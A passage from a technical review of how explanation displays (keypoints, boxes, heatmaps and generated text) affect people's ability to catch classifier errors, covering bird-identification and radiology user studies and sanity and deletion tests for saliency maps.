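The first two columns of figures come from Wickstrøm and colleagues. The other figures are calculated from their pooled percentages, so they don't account for differences between participants. d' measures sensitivity, and c measures the tendency to accept.

The three displays were almost equally good at helping people tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. Keypoints had the highest d', a measure of this ability, but led boxes by only 0.13. The displays differed in how readily people accepted a prediction. People who saw boxes caught more errors but also rejected more correct predictions, and these effects nearly cancel out in balanced accuracy.

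#### How small the numbers are

Fifty-one people made three judgements each, giving 153 judgements per method, and the percentages fit that total exactly. For keypoints, 88.16% is 67 of 76 and 35.06% is 27 of 77. For boxes, 46.05% is 35 of 76. The 11-point gap on wrong predictions is therefore a difference of eight judgements.

Wickstrøm and colleagues report that this gap was not statistically significant, which is consistent with the counts. Treating each judgement as independent gives a 95% confidence interval from about 4 points in favour of keypoints to 26 points in favour of boxes. The true uncertainty is greater because the study included only six wrong predictions per method. Replacing one picture that fooled everyone with one whose error was obvious to everyone would raise the hit rate by 17 points.

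On correct predictions, the researchers found a significant advantage for keypoints over boxes (p < 0.05). A standard two-sided comparison of the counts, 67 of 76 for keypoints and 60 of 77 for boxes, gives a p-value of about 0.09. Their test may have been one-sided or have used the four-point ratings, but either way the advantage is uncertain.

The difference in willingness to accept predictions is somewhat better supported. People accepted 117 of the 153 predictions shown with keypoints, 115 of those with heatmaps and 101 of those with boxes, although only about 76 in each group were correct. Under the same simple assumptions, the difference between keypoints and boxes has a p-value of about 0.04. Keypoints probably made people more inclined to accept predictions than boxes did, but it is not yet known whether keypoints improved sensitivity.

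Which display is better therefore depends on how serious a missed error is compared with a false alarm. At the keypoint classifier's error rate, 178 of 1,000 birds would be labeled wrongly. At the rates in the table, people with keypoints would catch 62 of those errors and wrongly reject 97 correct labels, while people with boxes would catch 82 and wrongly reject 181. People with boxes would thus catch 20 more errors but raise 84 more false alarms.

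#### Three formats or three classifiers

Each display in the study belonged to a different classifier, so the result can't be attributed to the dots, colours or boxes alone. PIP-Net, KMEx and the KCC make different mistakes, and some are easier to spot than others. Using pictures from the same classes reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because a mix-up between two sparrow species is harder to spot than one between a sparrow and a gull.

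The number of reference pictures also varied. On birds, a KMEx explanation involves one, a KCC explanation involves 2.2 on average, and a PIP-Net explanation involves four. People may have found the boxes harder to follow because there was more to inspect.

A cleaner experiment would take the matches of one classifier and draw them as dots for some participants and as boxes for others. Nguyen and colleagues came close when they used the same classifier, CHM-Corr, with its boxes shown and hidden. Like *HIVE*, the study had no group without explanations, so it can rank the three displays but can't show that any of them works better than a label alone.

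### The right part of the wrong bird

Participants rated the keypoint matches highest of the three methods, with an average quality score of 3.34 out of 4 when the prediction was correct and 3.10 when it was wrong. Boxes averaged 3.06 and 2.70, and heatmaps 2.84 and 2.50.

The rating of 3.10 probably explains much of the overreliance. When the dots join a bill to a bill and a wing to a wing, a person asked whether the matches are right can honestly say yes. But nearly every songbird has a bill and wings in the same places, so dozens of species may share these matches. The participant then takes a correctly matched wing as evidence that the bird is a House Wren. Wickstrøm and colleagues also link the high ratings to people's trust in wrong predictions, but they did not record which matches were shared between species, so this explanation is an inference.

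*PEEB* (Pham, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a bird classifier that finds 12 body parts, compares each with a written description for every species, and adds up the scores. To check whether its mistakes came from locating parts incorrectly, the researchers tested whether the box for each part contained the point that people had marked for it. The boxes missed the point 16.52% of the time when the classifier chose the wrong species and 16.14% of the time when it chose the right one. So the classifier located the parts about equally well in both cases, and most of its errors came from matching the right part to the wrong description.

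A reviewer of such a classifier learns very little from the position of the boxes about whether a prediction is right. The eyes were a partial exception, because the boxes missed them in 7.29% of wrong predictions and 3.93% of right ones. The boxes missed the nape about two-thirds of the time in both cases, and more often when the prediction was right. KCCs find parts differently, so these figures don't apply to them directly, but any display that shows a part is where it should be is likely to have a similar weakness.

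One of Pham and colleagues' examples shows how little two species may differ. Their classifier did not have Eastern Bluebird as an option, and it labelled a photograph of one "Indigo Bunting", another blue bird. The researchers copied the 12 Indigo Bunting descriptions, rewrote only those for the throat and wings to fit the bluebird, and added the result as a new class. The classifier then chose Eastern Bluebird. The other ten descriptions were identical for both birds, so in a display of 12 sound matches, only two would have helped anyone choose between them.

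### Were people more confident when they disagreed?

Wickstrøm and colleagues respond to the low hit rate by pointing to participants' confidence. They also asked participants whether they felt confident of making the right prediction from the explanation. Among people who rejected a prediction, confidence was higher with keypoints than with heatmaps or boxes. They conclude that keypoints make people more confident in correcting the model, and they see this as a step towards less automation bias.

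The comparison covers few of the judgements. The counts imply the following rejections for each display.

| Display | Predictions rejected | Rightly rejected | Share right | Wrong predictions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keypoints | 36 | 27 | 75% | 50 |
| Heatmaps | 38 | 27 | 71% | 49 |
| Boxes | 52 | 35 | 67% | 41 |

The last column shows overreliance, which doesn't depend on how confident people were when they rejected a prediction. People who used keypoints accepted fifty wrong predictions, more than with any other display.

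Selection alone could also produce the higher confidence. If keypoints make people reluctant to reject, those who still reject will mostly be sure. Suppose 36 people reject with high confidence under both displays, and another 16 reject hesitantly with boxes but accept with keypoints. The average confidence of the rejecters is then lower with boxes, even though the 36 are equally sure under both displays and 16 more people act on their doubts with boxes.

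Rejections were right slightly more often with keypoints (75% of 36) than with boxes (67% of 52). This would be expected if people using keypoints rejected only the clearest cases, but with so few rejections the difference could easily be due to chance. "Correcting" also overstates what participants did, since they saw no species names and proposed no other answer.

The reply would be much stronger if people had been more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. A reviewer's doubts would then be useful even when the final verdict was wrong, because a team could send the doubtful cases to an expert. The published comparison splits confidence by whether people agreed with the classifier, so it doesn't show whether they were more confident when they were right.

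### Putting names to the dots

Wickstrøm and colleagues propose automatic text labels to reduce reader bias, their term for people interpreting the same dot differently. To produce the labels, they use VLParts, a model that divides a picture into parts and names each one from an open vocabulary, instead of the original step that cuts the bird into segments. The rest of the method stays the same. This version classified birds correctly 82.7% of the time, half a percentage point more than the version without names, and its explanations involved three reference pictures on average.

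Those are the only results they give for the labels. The user study compared unlabelled dots with boxes and heatmaps, so apparently nobody has tested whether the names help people understand the matches or reject wrong ones. The names probably wouldn't help much with catching errors. The label "wing" clarifies what the dot refers to, but the participants already accepted most of the matches without labels. To catch the mislabelled wren, a reviewer needs to know what the wing or the head looks like in each species, and a part name doesn't provide that information.

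Pham and colleagues' classifier comes closer, because its descriptions name a trait as well as a part. For a Northern Cardinal, the beak is "stout, conical, and orange", and the display shows a score for how well each region fits its description. The descriptions do affect the classifier's decisions, since shuffling them between species cut accuracy on CUB from 64.33% to 0.88%, roughly the level of guessing. An older classifier that included the species name with each written description lost only about one point in the same test, so the descriptions themselves contributed little to its decisions.

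A description can influence the classifier's prediction and still mislead the reader. The language model GPT-4 wrote the descriptions from the species name alone. Pham and colleagues checked the descriptions for 20 species by hand and found that 45% needed correcting, with the highest rate, 60%, for the back and wings. GPT-4 described the Blue Bunting's blue belly as "soft, creamy white" and used the same words for a quail's cinnamon belly and a flycatcher's yellow one. The researchers believe that training on such descriptions taught the classifier a meaning of "creamy white" that people don't share. A reviewer who compared those words with the photograph could reject a correct label.

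When Pham and colleagues revised the descriptions of 17 species, choosing wording that the trained model could already respond to, accuracy on those species rose by an average of 10.8 points. After further training on CUB, the classifier's overall accuracy reached 88.80%, so using named parts does not have to lower accuracy the way counting keypoints does. They did not test the display on reviewers.

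### Showing the parts that separate two species

Wickstrøm and colleagues suggest finding keypoints that are specific to a class and removing those that many classes share, but they say this is not straightforward and leave it to future work. One difficulty is that whether a part is distinctive depends on which classes are being compared. The eyebrow separates a Marsh Wren from a House Wren but not from another wren with a pale eyebrow, so the software would have to choose the parts separately for each pair of classes.

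In interviews with Kim and colleagues, Merlin users said that developers should choose prototypes together with experts and users, so that explanations focus on the features birders use. This would work for birds, which have a long tradition of field guides, but would take much more effort for subjects without one.

Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DisParQ*, separate what a part is from what it looks like. They train a module on top of a vision transformer to assign every patch of a picture to exactly one part, such as a dog's nose, and to record in a separate code how that nose differs from the typical one. The parts are designed to be shared across categories, so a nose counts as the same part on any breed. This shows reviewers the problem with plain keypoints, which is that the better a method matches noses across breeds, the less a matched nose reveals about the breed. The useful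 evidence is then in the appearance code, and a display could show only the parts whose appearance differs between the two leading classes. The user study examined how consistent the parts are from picture to picture, so the effect on error detection is unknown.

The most direct evidence that better selection helps is for whole comparison images. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) compared ordinary nearest neighbours with examples that software chose using features. Participants rated how correct each prediction seemed.

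| Examples shown | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 4.35 | 2.83 | 1.52 |
| Feature-guided choice | 4.33 | 2.49 | 1.84 |

People became more doubtful about wrong predictions and no more doubtful about correct ones, and the interaction was statistically significant (p = 0.003). With PIP-Net's boxes, by contrast, people caught more errors but also raised more false alarms. The average rating for wrong predictions fell by about 0.6 of a standard deviation, a fair-sized effect for changing which pictures are shown. Average ratings don't show what share of the errors people would have rejected, however. No one has run the same comparison with keypoints.

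### Does a dot show what the classifier used?

The matches are faithful in the sense that their vote decides the label. But a dot also implies that the evidence came from the spot it marks, which may not be true in a vision transformer. The network repeatedly mixes information between all the squares of a picture, so by the end the token for the bill can also carry information about the rest of the bird and whatever it is sitting on.

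*Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) measured how much this mixing matters for classifiers whose explanations use parts or prototypes. The researchers passed each explained region through the network by itself, so that its features could not include information from the surrounding image. On CUB, accuracy fell from 82.9% to 42.6% for ProtoPNet and from 82.5% to 0.7% for ProtoViT, a newer related model. Retraining under the same restriction recovered only part of the loss, with ProtoPNet reaching 54.3%.

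They also painted over a part in the picture and measured how much evidence the classifier still attributed to it. If the evidence had come from the part, most of it should have disappeared. When they replaced the part with the average colour, the five part- and prototype-based classifiers they tested kept 66% to 86% of the evidence.

Tomczyk and colleagues did not test KCCs, but the concern applies to them in principle, because KCCs take their vectors from the same kind of network and average tokens that the network has already mixed. The concern is most serious for an auditor. The foreground mask keeps dots off the fence behind a wren, but if the network has processed the whole photograph first, the tokens for the bird's feet may still contain information about the fence. The display would then show a match between two pairs of feet when the classifier had partly matched two fences. A heatmap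 might have highlighted part of the fence and given the auditor a clue.

Tomczyk and colleagues responded by building IsoPartFormer, a classifier that computes the evidence for each part only from that part's own squares. Two parts can exchange information only in a separate term, which the display attributes to the pair. This restriction reduces the largest version's accuracy on birds only slightly, from 92.6% with free mixing to 91.9%.

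The researchers then tested it on 33 people in a pilot study based on *HIVE*. Participants used explanations to predict the model's answer and to pick the true species from four candidates, where guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

| Explanation | Model's answer predicted | True species, all images | True species, model right | Confidence when wrong | Confidence when right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
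| IsoPartFormer | 51.5% | 43.4% | 57.1% | 2.32 | 2.95 |
| Grad-CAM | 38.4% | 40.4% | 49.0% | 2.34 | 2.70 |
| ProtoViT | 46.5% | 39.4% | 54.0% | 2.42 | 2.51 |
| PDiscoFormer | 33.3% | 25.3% | 30.0% | 2.54 | 2.40 |

IsoPartFormer ranked first on every measure, but the percentages are consistent with 99 judgements per method, which would mean only three more correct species choices than Grad-CAM. Tomczyk and colleagues report a significant difference only between IsoPartFormer and PDiscoFormer, another part-based classifier.

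The study doesn't list results for images that the model got wrong, but its other figures allow an estimate. If about half of the 99 judgements concerned such images, people with IsoPartFormer found the true species for about 30% of them and people with Grad-CAM for slightly more, both close to guessing. Evidence that really comes from the marked part seems to have helped people predict the model's answer, which they did about half the time, but it doesn't seem to have helped them much to identify the species when the model was wrong.

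The confidence columns compare how confident people were when right and when wrong, a comparison missing from the keypoint study. People with IsoPartFormer were 0.63 points more confident when their answer was right than when it was wrong, compared with 0.36 for Grad-CAM and 0.09 for ProtoViT. With PDiscoFormer, they were slightly more confident when wrong. The sample is small, so the ranking could change, but a display that makes people less confident when they are wrong would be useful to a reviewer who can ask for a second opinion.

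## Do text explanations make reviewers more careful or more trusting?

In an experiment with clinicians, those who saw only text explanations were less likely to reject wrong advice than those who saw heatmaps. Text and a heatmap together worked better, but only when the quality of the explanation matched the correctness of the advice. Many reviewers prefer text because it can name the evidence, which they can then check against the image, whereas a keypoint or heatmap leaves them to work out what the classifier found there.

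### How software produces the text

One way to generate text explanations is to train a model on reasons that people have written. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) uses reasons from radiologists' reports, each linking a finding to the evidence on a chest X-ray. The system first turns the X-ray into a 7 by 7 grid of features, which the classifier uses to choose a finding such as pneumonia. A text generator then writes the explanation from the same features and the chosen finding.

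The generator therefore has access to the image and the classifier's answer, but not to the steps between them. It can correctly describe a shadow on the lung without being able to report whether that shadow led the classifier to its answer. It also supports whatever answer it is given, so if the classifier has wrongly chosen pneumonia, the generator still produces what a radiologist might write in support of pneumonia.

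Another method uses a vision-language model, which takes pictures and text as input and writes text. The same model can answer a question about a picture and give its reasons, in either order. Reasons written after the answer can't have produced it. If the model writes the reasons first, they become part of the input for the answer and may influence it, but the answer can also depend on things they leave out.

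The model may also rely more on the answers that usually go with a question than on the picture. *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026) tested this on 200 skin images with the main lesion covered. The model should have declined to diagnose, but in 88% of cases it diagnosed basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. When a model can name a disease without seeing the lesion, a fluent description of the lesion is weak evidence that the model used the lesion to reach its diagnosis. The researchers also tried a prompt that makes the model describe the visible features before it gives a diagnosis.

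A language model can also put an existing heatmap into words. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a picture of each explanation graphic and notes on the task, the classifier and its performance, but no access to the classifier itself. The model can accurately describe where the colour is and how to read it, but if the heatmap is unfaithful, so is the description. The model can also add its own errors. For example, it might write "the classifier relied on the eyebrow" when the heatmap only shows red on the wren's head.

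### Eighty-five clinicians and four displays

Kayser and colleagues recruited 85 medical students and doctors who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays, 20 with each of four displays: the AI's advice alone, the advice with a Grad-CAM heatmap, with text, and with both. The advice was a single finding, such as "Pneumonia". Participants also read background on the patient, then rated the finding "not present", "maybe present" or "definitely present".

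The researchers selected the cases so that the advice was right in 70% of them. They told participants that each display belonged to a different AI model, but all four used the same classifier. Participants saw the displays in random order. The most accurate fifth of participants earned double pay.

Three experienced radiologists had already judged whether each piece of advice was right. They also rated, from 1 to 7, how correct the heatmap, the text and the two together were. For wrong advice, they rated how well the explanation identified findings relevant to the suggested diagnosis. An explanation of a wrong diagnosis could therefore score well, for example if it accurately described a shadow that several diseases can cause. These ratings measure whether the explanations are medically correct, not whether they are faithful or plausible.

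Averaged over all the X-rays, participants' accuracy did not differ significantly between the four displays. When the advice was wrong, however, people with text alone were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than people with heatmaps and 7.3 points less accurate than people with both. These are differences in the hit rate, because an accurate response to wrong advice is to reject it. The figures come from a statistical model that adjusts for differences in participants' skill and in the difficulty of the images.

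Text seems to have made people more willing to accept advice in general. In this experiment, 30 out of 100 X-rays came with wrong advice, so a hit rate 6.2 points lower means people caught about two fewer errors. Since overall accuracy was much the same, people with text must also have accepted about two more of the 70 correct suggestions. Together, these changes would raise acceptance by nearly four points. Kayser and colleagues observed a similar difference, with people agreeing with the AI 67.3% of the time when they had text, compared with an average of 63.8% for the other displays. In signal detection terms, the criterion moved towards acceptance, with no sign of better sensitivity.

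The researchers suspect that assertive, human-sounding language encourages trust. Their text generator had learned from real reports how radiologists express doubt, so its text did not always sound confident.

#### Revealing, confusing, misleading and convincing explanations

Kayser and colleagues sorted the cases by whether the advice was right and whether the radiologists' rating of the explanation was in the lower or upper half. They published an example of each combination.

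| Case | Advice | Explanation rating | Example | Effect on participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revealing | Wrong | Low | The AI suggested atelectasis, a collapse of part of the lung | The poor explanations helped people notice the error |
| Confusing | Right | Low | The AI suggested aspiration, the inhaling of food or fluid | People were less accurate than with advice alone |
| Misleading | Wrong | High | The AI suggested alveolar haemorrhage, bleeding into the air sacs | The explanations led people to accept the error |
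| Convincing | Right | High | The AI suggested pneumonia | People were highly accurate, especially with text |

A poor explanation of wrong advice can warn the reviewer, as red on the fence would in the Marsh Wren example. Text was less useful as a warning than the visual displays because its quality influenced people's decisions less. In misleading cases, people with text were 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than people with no explanation. In confusing cases, they were 6.6 points more accurate than people with heatmaps and 5.7 points more accurate than people with both. They did better because they accepted correct advice even when the text was poor, but the same tendency would lead them to accept wrong advice.

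Kayser and colleagues made many comparisons, which makes it more likely that some differences are due to chance. Some effects were no longer significant after they corrected for this. The penalties of 6.2 and 7.3 points were significant only at the 5% level before the correction, so their exact size is uncertain. These penalties are also relative to other explanations, and the evidence that text is worse than advice alone comes mainly from the misleading cases.

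#### The popular format and the extra seconds

After the last X-ray, participants ranked the four displays.

| Display | Average rank (1 is best) | Ranked first by | Seconds per X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 2.98 | 14.4% | 36.0 |
| Heatmap | 3.11 | 6.7% | 39.6 |
| Text | 1.85 | 38.9% | 42.8 |
| Heatmap and text | 2.05 | 40.0% | 43.1 |

Text had the best average rank and scored highest on all five qualities in the final survey, including trust and transparency. Participants estimated that the AI with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although both used the same classifier. They liked heatmaps least, but were better at rejecting wrong advice with heatmaps than with text.

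People spent 6.8 seconds longer on an X-ray with text than with advice alone, and 7.1 seconds longer with both. Across 1,000 X-rays, the combination would add about two hours. The extra time seems more likely to come from reading the text than from greater care, because the correctness of the explanation had no significant effect on how long people took. If they had been checking the text against the X-ray, faulty text would probably have slowed them down.

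### Text and heatmap together

The combination did best in the revealing and convincing cases, where the quality of the explanation matched the correctness of the advice. Accuracy there was 6.3 percentage points higher than with advice alone, 7.1 higher than with text and 4.5 higher than with heatmaps. The estimated accuracy with text was 76.5%, which implies about 77% for advice alone, 79% for heatmaps and 84% for the combination. The combination's advantage remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

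When quality and correctness did not match, accuracy fell by 4.9 points with heatmaps and by 3.9 points with the combination, though the second drop was not quite significant (p = 0.06). A designer can't show explanations only when the two match, because that would require knowing in advance whether the advice is wrong. Kayser and colleagues chose their cases to spread the ratings as evenly as possible, so the experiment doesn't show how often each kind of case would occur in a hospital.

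Explanations of wrong advice tended to get lower ratings, so a poor explanation can warn reviewers that the advice may be wrong. A more capable text generator could weaken this link. If it can find real features in the image to support almost any diagnosis, it will mislead reviewers in cases where a poorer explanation would have revealed the error. Nobody has tested this directly in the clinicians' task, but the possibility is a reason not to assume that better-written explanations improve review.

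Kayser and colleagues suggest that people combined visual and verbal cues to tell when the AI was wrong. The heatmap probably did much to help them notice errors. When participants rightly rejected the AI's advice, they rated heatmaps as more useful the less correct the heatmaps were. Their ratings of text, and of text combined with heatmaps, showed no such pattern. A heatmap also lets reviewers check the text against a location in the image. If the text describes a shadow at the base of the left lung but the heatmap highlights the right shoulder, the reviewer can see that something is wrong.

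#### Text written from the heatmap

In the X-ray experiment, the heatmap and the text came from different parts of the system, so they could conflict. Such conflicts are less likely when a language model writes the text from the heatmap, as in the experiment by Truss and colleagues.

The study recruited 128 people online in August 2026 and showed each person seven explanation graphics, once with text from GPT-5.6 Sol and once without. Only one graphic concerned a photograph. It used a heatmap to mark a suspected defect on a circuit board. The others explained predictions from text or tables, such as credit risk and demand for rental bikes. After each graphic, participants rated two statements from 1 to 5, one about understanding how the model works and one about trusting its prediction.

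Truss and colleagues analysed 1,782 assessments with a mixed-effects model, which separates the effect of the text from each participant's general tendency to give high or low ratings. Their model also adjusted for the scenario and the order of presentation.

| Rating | Without text | With text | Estimated effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived understanding | 3.61 | 3.96 | +0.35 | 0.27 to 0.43 |
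| Perceived trust | 3.76 | 4.01 | +0.26 | 0.18 to 0.33 |

Both effects were significant (p < 0.001). Understanding rose most for the circuit board, by 0.53 points, and people who rarely used explanation tools gained more than regular users. Only 75 of the 128 participants passed all the attention and honesty checks, but their results were similar. An earlier run with 63 people and text from an older model, GPT-4o, also found gains in both ratings.

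The experiment did not test whether people understood the graphics correctly or could tell right predictions from wrong ones. The published ratings also don't show whether trust rose less for wrong predictions. Nearly all of the gain in trust was statistically associated with the gain in perceived understanding. Truss and colleagues accept that this perceived understanding could be real or illusory, and they recommend that designers of high-stakes systems also test error detection.

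The instructions to GPT-5.6 Sol may have contributed to the gain in trust, because they were to present the graphic as a decision-support tool and include any relevant improvements in accuracy. The text for the circuit board ended with a result from an earlier study, in which heatmaps raised inspectors' balanced accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. People who saw only the heatmap did not see this result. The result also came from a task in which a heatmap can point directly to the damaged part, unlike a task in which a classifier confuses two wrens.

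Other parts of the same text might make a reviewer more careful, such as the explanation that the heatmap shows where the model detected an anomaly but not why, and the instruction to check that area for a missing or misaligned component. An experiment could compare such instructions with praise for the system, using misclassified circuit boards.

### Radiologists and step-by-step reasons

A more recent study, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), found a more favourable result for text. In it, 101 radiologists in the United States each reviewed 20 cases, with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image per case, and wrote their own diagnoses. One group worked without AI. The other three saw output from GPT-4, an older vision-language model, in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little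 or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or step-by-step reasons leading to one diagnosis.

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasons were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, 9.7 points more accurate than those who saw the list, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little explanation. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the AI's reasoning helps physicians identify and correct its errors.

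The results for wrong diagnoses give this conclusion little support. The table shows how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4 when its diagnosis was wrong. For the list, only the diagnosis GPT-4 put first counts.

| Format | Wrong diagnosis followed, explanation correct | Wrong diagnosis followed, explanation also wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no explanation | 25.0% | 30.6% |
| List of five diagnoses | 63.3% | 80.0% |
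| Step-by-step reasons | No such cases | 30.4% |

Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasons as with hardly any explanation, so the gain in accuracy must have come mostly from something else, possibly better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and in 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. That difference, one more correct case out of 20, could add up to five percentage points to the accuracy of a radiologist who always followed the advice.

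Two further analyses were designed to remove this difference. The first adjusted for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct, and step-by-step reasons still performed best. The second used only cases in which GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, and showed no significant benefit from step-by-step reasons. Spitzer and colleagues note that the second analysis leaves out cases where the AI's help mattered most.

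The list of five diagnoses did surprisingly badly. When Nguyen and colleagues showed people reviewing bird labels images from five rival species, they rejected more labels. Here, radiologists who read a list of rival diagnoses followed a wrong first choice at least 63% of the time. The list ranked the diagnoses by likelihood and gave a reason for each, which may have made it seem that the alternatives had already been considered and rejected. GPT-4 also made different mistakes in each format, so some of the difference between formats could come from errors that were harder to spot.

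A wrong answer can be persuasive when it appears to have support, even without an image. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) report on physicians who answered written questions about skin disease with AI advice. When the advice was wrong, physicians kept a correct answer 92% of the time if they thought the AI's citations did not support the advice, but 34.8% of the time if they thought one did.

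### A score for the explanation

Software can also check the text before a person reads it. *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with people who judged a vision-language model's answers about pictures they could not see. A blind person who uses an AI assistant is in this position, which is harder than an ordinary reviewer's because the reader can't compare the text with the picture.

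He and colleagues calculated two scores for each explanation. Visual fidelity measures whether the details in the text are really in the picture. One model turns the text into yes-or-no questions, and another answers them by looking at the picture:

visual fidelity = details confirmed / details checked

Contrastiveness measures whether the text favours the chosen answer over the alternatives. The software hides the names of the answers in the text, then estimates how strongly the remaining words support each one:

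contrastiveness = support for the chosen answer / total support for all possible answers

In one example, a model asked to name the time of day in a photograph wrongly answered "noon" and cited a clock on a building and the position of the shadows. The explanation's fidelity score was 0.50 because the picture did not confirm some details. Its contrastiveness score was 0.57 because it would have suited "afternoon" nearly as well.

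The experiment used a balanced set of 100 questions from each of two image collections, with 30 participants per display for each collection. On one collection, adding the product of the two scores to the explanation raised accuracy by 11.1 percentage points and cut overreliance by 15.4 points. It also reduced wrongful rejections by 5.3 points, so people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more sceptical. These figures exclude judgements that participants marked "unsure".

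People benefited from the score rather than the text. They did about equally well when the same number had a different name, such as "AI confidence", so they may have treated it as an ordinary confidence score. A written list of the details that the second model had or had not confirmed worked at least as well as the fidelity score, and it would give a reviewer who can see the picture something specific to check. But people were less accurate with a written account of which other answers the text would fit than with the contrastiveness score.

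The two scores would differ for the mislabelled wren. The explanation "House Wren, because of the brown plumage, the barred wings and the slim bill" has a fidelity of 1, because all three details are in the photograph. But the description fits a Marsh Wren equally well. If those are the only two options, contrastiveness is 0.5, and so is the product of the two scores. From the low product, the reviewer could correctly conclude that the evidence doesn't settle which species it is.

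If the model adds a fourth, false detail, "and there is no white eyebrow," fidelity drops to 0.75 because three of the four details are correct. Contrastiveness might rise to 0.9, since the absence of an eyebrow points strongly to a House Wren. The product is then about 0.68, higher than before, even though the new detail makes the explanation wrong. Like keypoint counting, the fidelity score weights every detail equally, including the one that decides the species.

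## What happens when the explanation itself is wrong?

An explanation can be wrong about the classifier or wrong about the picture. If the classifier based its label on a fence, a text that attributes the label to the bird's plumage is wrong about the classifier, even if the photograph shows every feature the text names. If the classifier missed a Marsh Wren's white eyebrow and chose "House Wren" for that reason, the text "no white eyebrow" is right about the classifier but wrong about the picture, because the photograph shows the eyebrow.

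A reviewer can catch the false claim about the eyebrow by looking at the bird, but nothing on the screen shows that the classifier based its label on the fence. Someone has to experiment on the classifier to find that out, ideally before any reviewer sees the display.

### Scrambling the weights

A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they hold everything the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues reasoned that a heatmap is useful for finding faults in a network only if it changes when the weights change. Their illustration is a classifier with two inputs and the score

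f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

The gradients of this score are w₁ and w₂. If the weights are 3 and 1, a heatmap made from gradients marks the first input as three times as influential as the second. If the weights are swapped, the heatmap's values swap too. A program that traces outlines in the picture would draw the same map both times, even if that map looked sensible.

In real networks, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights with random numbers and compared the heatmaps before and after. In some tests they randomized the whole network at once, and in others they randomized one layer after another until nothing trained was left. They also randomized single layers and left the rest intact. Rank correlation is one way to compare two maps, and it measures how closely the pixels keep their order of importance. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review,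 describes a companion test in which researchers train a second network on the same pictures with shuffled labels. Its heatmaps should also differ from the original network's.

According to the review, Guided Grad-CAM, which brought out the tiger cat's stripes, was one of the methods that did not depend on the classifier's weights. Some of its fine detail may come from the outlines in the picture. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), integrated gradients, which adds up gradients as the picture fades in from a blank, behaved as it should. The rank correlation dropped close to zero once the last layer was randomized, and stayed there.

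A failed sanity check doesn't necessarily mean that the method is faulty, because the result depends on the pictures. If a picture contains a single object, the maps for trained and random networks may both highlight it because there is nothing else to highlight. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation, the source of the fine detail in Guided Grad-CAM, passed this version of the check. A method can also pass while highlighting the wrong region, since a map can respond to the network's weights without being correct.

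### Deleting the highlighted region

A deletion test checks the map more directly. If the red region drove the score, removing it should lower the score more than removing an equally large region chosen some other way.

In an invented example, a photograph scores 0.90 for House Wren. The software divides it into 16 squares and blurs one after another, starting with the reddest on the heatmap, and records the score each time. It then does the same with three maps that have nothing to do with the classifier: random squares, a blob in the centre, and an edge map, which shows the outlines in the picture.

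| Squares chosen by | 1 blurred | 2 blurred | 3 blurred | 4 blurred | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| Random | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.125 |
| Centre | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.300 |
| Edges | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.150 |

The heatmap's average drop is twice that of the random squares, so it would pass a test against random squares alone. But the blob in the centre has an even larger average drop. Photographers usually put the bird in the middle, and a reviewer would learn less about the classifier from this heatmap than from assuming that it relies on the middle of the image.

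Some researchers report the average remaining score, called deletion AUC, instead of the average drop. A lower value is better. The heatmap in the table would have a deletion AUC of 0.65, though real tests usually continue until the whole image has been removed.

Blurred or blanked squares also make a picture unlike anything in the training set, so the score may fall because the picture is strange. Controls help because they make the picture about equally strange, but the result can still depend on what the software puts in the gap.

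### Heatmaps as evidence of forgery

Online marketplaces approve refunds based on customers' photographs, which anyone can now forge with an image generator. Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, built a detector for such forgeries and tested whether a heatmap could serve as evidence alongside its classification. They compared 15 heatmap methods and the three controls on 200 photographs with a local AI edit and 60 fully generated images, deleting image regions by blurring them. A map passed if its average drop was larger than a random map's, with the 95% confidence interval for the difference entirely above zero.

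The table lists the advantage of the two other controls and ten of the methods over the random map, measured on the detector's raw score.

| Map | Edited photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | +0.177, pass | +0.106, pass |
| Occlusion | +0.176, pass | +0.113, pass |
| Attention rollout | +0.159, pass | +0.078, pass |
| Region ensemble | +0.155, pass | +0.059, pass |
| SmoothGrad | +0.128, pass | +0.069, pass |
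| Integrated gradients | +0.119, pass | +0.069, pass |
| Raw attention | +0.065, pass | −0.032, fail |
| LayerCAM | +0.025, fail | +0.015, fail |
| Grad-CAM for transformers | +0.006, fail | −0.042, fail |
| Grad-CAM++ | −0.002, fail | −0.016, fail |
| Centre (control) | +0.037, fail | −0.058, fail |
| Edges (control) | +0.015, fail | −0.037, fail |

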